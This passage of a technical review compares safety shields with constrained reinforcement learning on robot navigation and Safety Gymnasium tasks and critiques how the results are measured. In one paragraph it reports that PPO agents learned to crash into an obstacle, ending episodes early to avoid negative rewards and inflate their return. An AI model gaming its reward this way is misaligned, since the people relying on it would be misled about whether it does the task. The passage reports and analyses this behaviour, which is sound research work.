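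None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment, but their experiments don't include a shield. A filtered agent with a return of 2 and no violations would look worse than CUP in a table of returns, even though only the filtered agent would satisfy the requirement.

### Shields and constrained learning on the same maps

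*A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2025) tested both approaches on a simulated wheeled robot that drives to one goal after another and detects obstacles with a laser scanner. One map has five pillars, and the other two also have L-shaped walls, where a robot can get stuck much as it did at the flat wall.

The fixed shield is a hand-tuned predictive filter that keeps a minimum distance from the nearest obstacles. When several obstacles are nearby, it may find no plan that satisfies every distance requirement.

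The dynamic shield replaces the strict distance requirement with a cost that grows as the robot approaches an obstacle. A second learning agent, the supervisor, sets the weight of each obstacle and decides how closely the shield should follow the proposed action. The supervisor receives a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck, and a smaller one whenever the shield changes an action. The smaller penalty grows with the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the supervisor learns to interfere mainly when the robot is close to an obstacle.

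The unshielded agents used SAC, either without a constraint or with one of two Lagrangian methods. One of these, SAC-PID, damps the swings of the multiplier. All agents trained for a million steps with three seeds. The paper shows the results as curves, which give this ranking:

| Method | Goals reached | Collisions during training |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without a constraint | most on all three maps | many |
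| SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID | fewer than unconstrained SAC | fewer than unconstrained SAC |
| Dynamic shield | more than the fixed shield on the harder maps | almost none |
| Fixed shield | fewest on the two maps with walls | none |

Some of the unshielded agents collided up to 200 times. On the maps with walls, the constrained agents reached more goals than the fixed shield allowed, but they also collided more often, so part of their lead may come from taking more risk.

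The two shields make a better comparison because both kept collisions at or near zero. The robot reached more goals on the harder maps with the dynamic shield, so the fixed shield probably prevented it from earning reward that was available at almost the same level of safety. Blocked safe actions and time spent stuck may both have contributed to this loss. But the dynamic shield does not enforce the strict distance requirement, so a small part of its gain could still come from taking more risk.

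Dawood and colleagues judge the methods mainly by the ratio of goals to collisions, and count zero collisions as one to avoid dividing by zero. An agent with 500 goals and no collisions then scores the same as one with 1,000 goals and two collisions. An operator who can't accept any collision would prefer the first agent, so the separate counts are more useful than the ratio.

Both shields also start with a model of the robot's motion, while the Lagrangian agents have to learn everything by driving. All the methods train for the same number of steps, but the dynamic shield trains two agents in that time and updates the supervisor more often than the task agent. The curves stop at a million steps, so they can't show whether the unshielded agents would catch up with more training.

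### Learned shields and unequal baselines

*Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Sauer, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, compares constrained learning with shields that the agent also has to learn, so neither approach starts with more knowledge. One of these shields, SEditor, trains a second policy to change the first policy's proposed actions to reduce cost. Because this second policy is learned, SEditor does not guarantee safety.

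In the thesis's Safety Gymnasium tasks, any violation ends the episode and incurs a cost of 1, so the budget is the permitted probability of a violation per episode. Sauer set it to 0.394, which corresponds to a risk of about one in 2,000 per step over 1,000 steps. Each method trained for 10 million steps with five seeds.

SEditor often earned 20% to 30% more than the other methods in the long run, and almost three times as much on one harder goal task. Its violation rate stayed close to the limit, while CPO was generally safer and earned less. Some of SEditor's lead may therefore come from using more of the permitted risk. SEditor also used larger neural networks, so we can't attribute its lead to the shield alone.

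Sauer then tightened the limit on one goal task without retuning the methods. CPO met limits of 0.25 and 0.1, but its return fell. SEditor's return stayed about the same, but it met only the 0.25 limit, so at tighter limits it kept its reward partly by exceeding them. Neither method solved the task at a limit of 0.01. PPO-Lagrangian had a violation rate of about 0.5 at every limit, no better than unconstrained PPO.

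A simpler task in the thesis shows how crashing can raise an agent's return. The robot loses points at every step according to its distance from the goal, and a collision with the obstacle ends the episode. PPO and PPO-Lagrangian never reached the goal, but learned to drive straight into the obstacle, which stopped the losses early and gave them a high return. Ending episodes at a violation therefore makes unsafe agents look better when rewards are negative, whereas it made them look worse in the earlier examples.

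How researchers tune a penalty can also decide the comparison. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) compares shields with agents that choose among short, ready-made sequences of actions. For the version with a penalty, the researchers tried six values from 0.1 to 1 and kept the one with the fewest violations. This is sensible if safety comes first, but it may select an overly cautious agent. Even if a shielded agent earns more than this one, an agent trained with a smaller penalty might have earned more than both, with a few more violations.

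Hamel-De le Court and colleagues come closest to comparing methods at an equal level of safety. In additional experiments, they raised the permitted risk to 50%, because PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had struggled with stricter limits, and averaged three runs of each method. In a grid with bombs and in a media streaming task, CPO stayed roughly within the limit and found the best policy, but much more slowly than the shielded agent did. PPO-Lagrangian didn't converge in either task. In the other four environments, neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian converged within a million steps.

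CPO eventually succeeded on those two tasks, which suggests that most of the difference there was in learning speed, as it was for Oh and colleagues' CPO agent in their Goal task. But the shield, unlike the constrained learners, again had a model of everything relevant to safety. Part of its head start therefore came from the work of building that model, which a count of training steps doesn't include.
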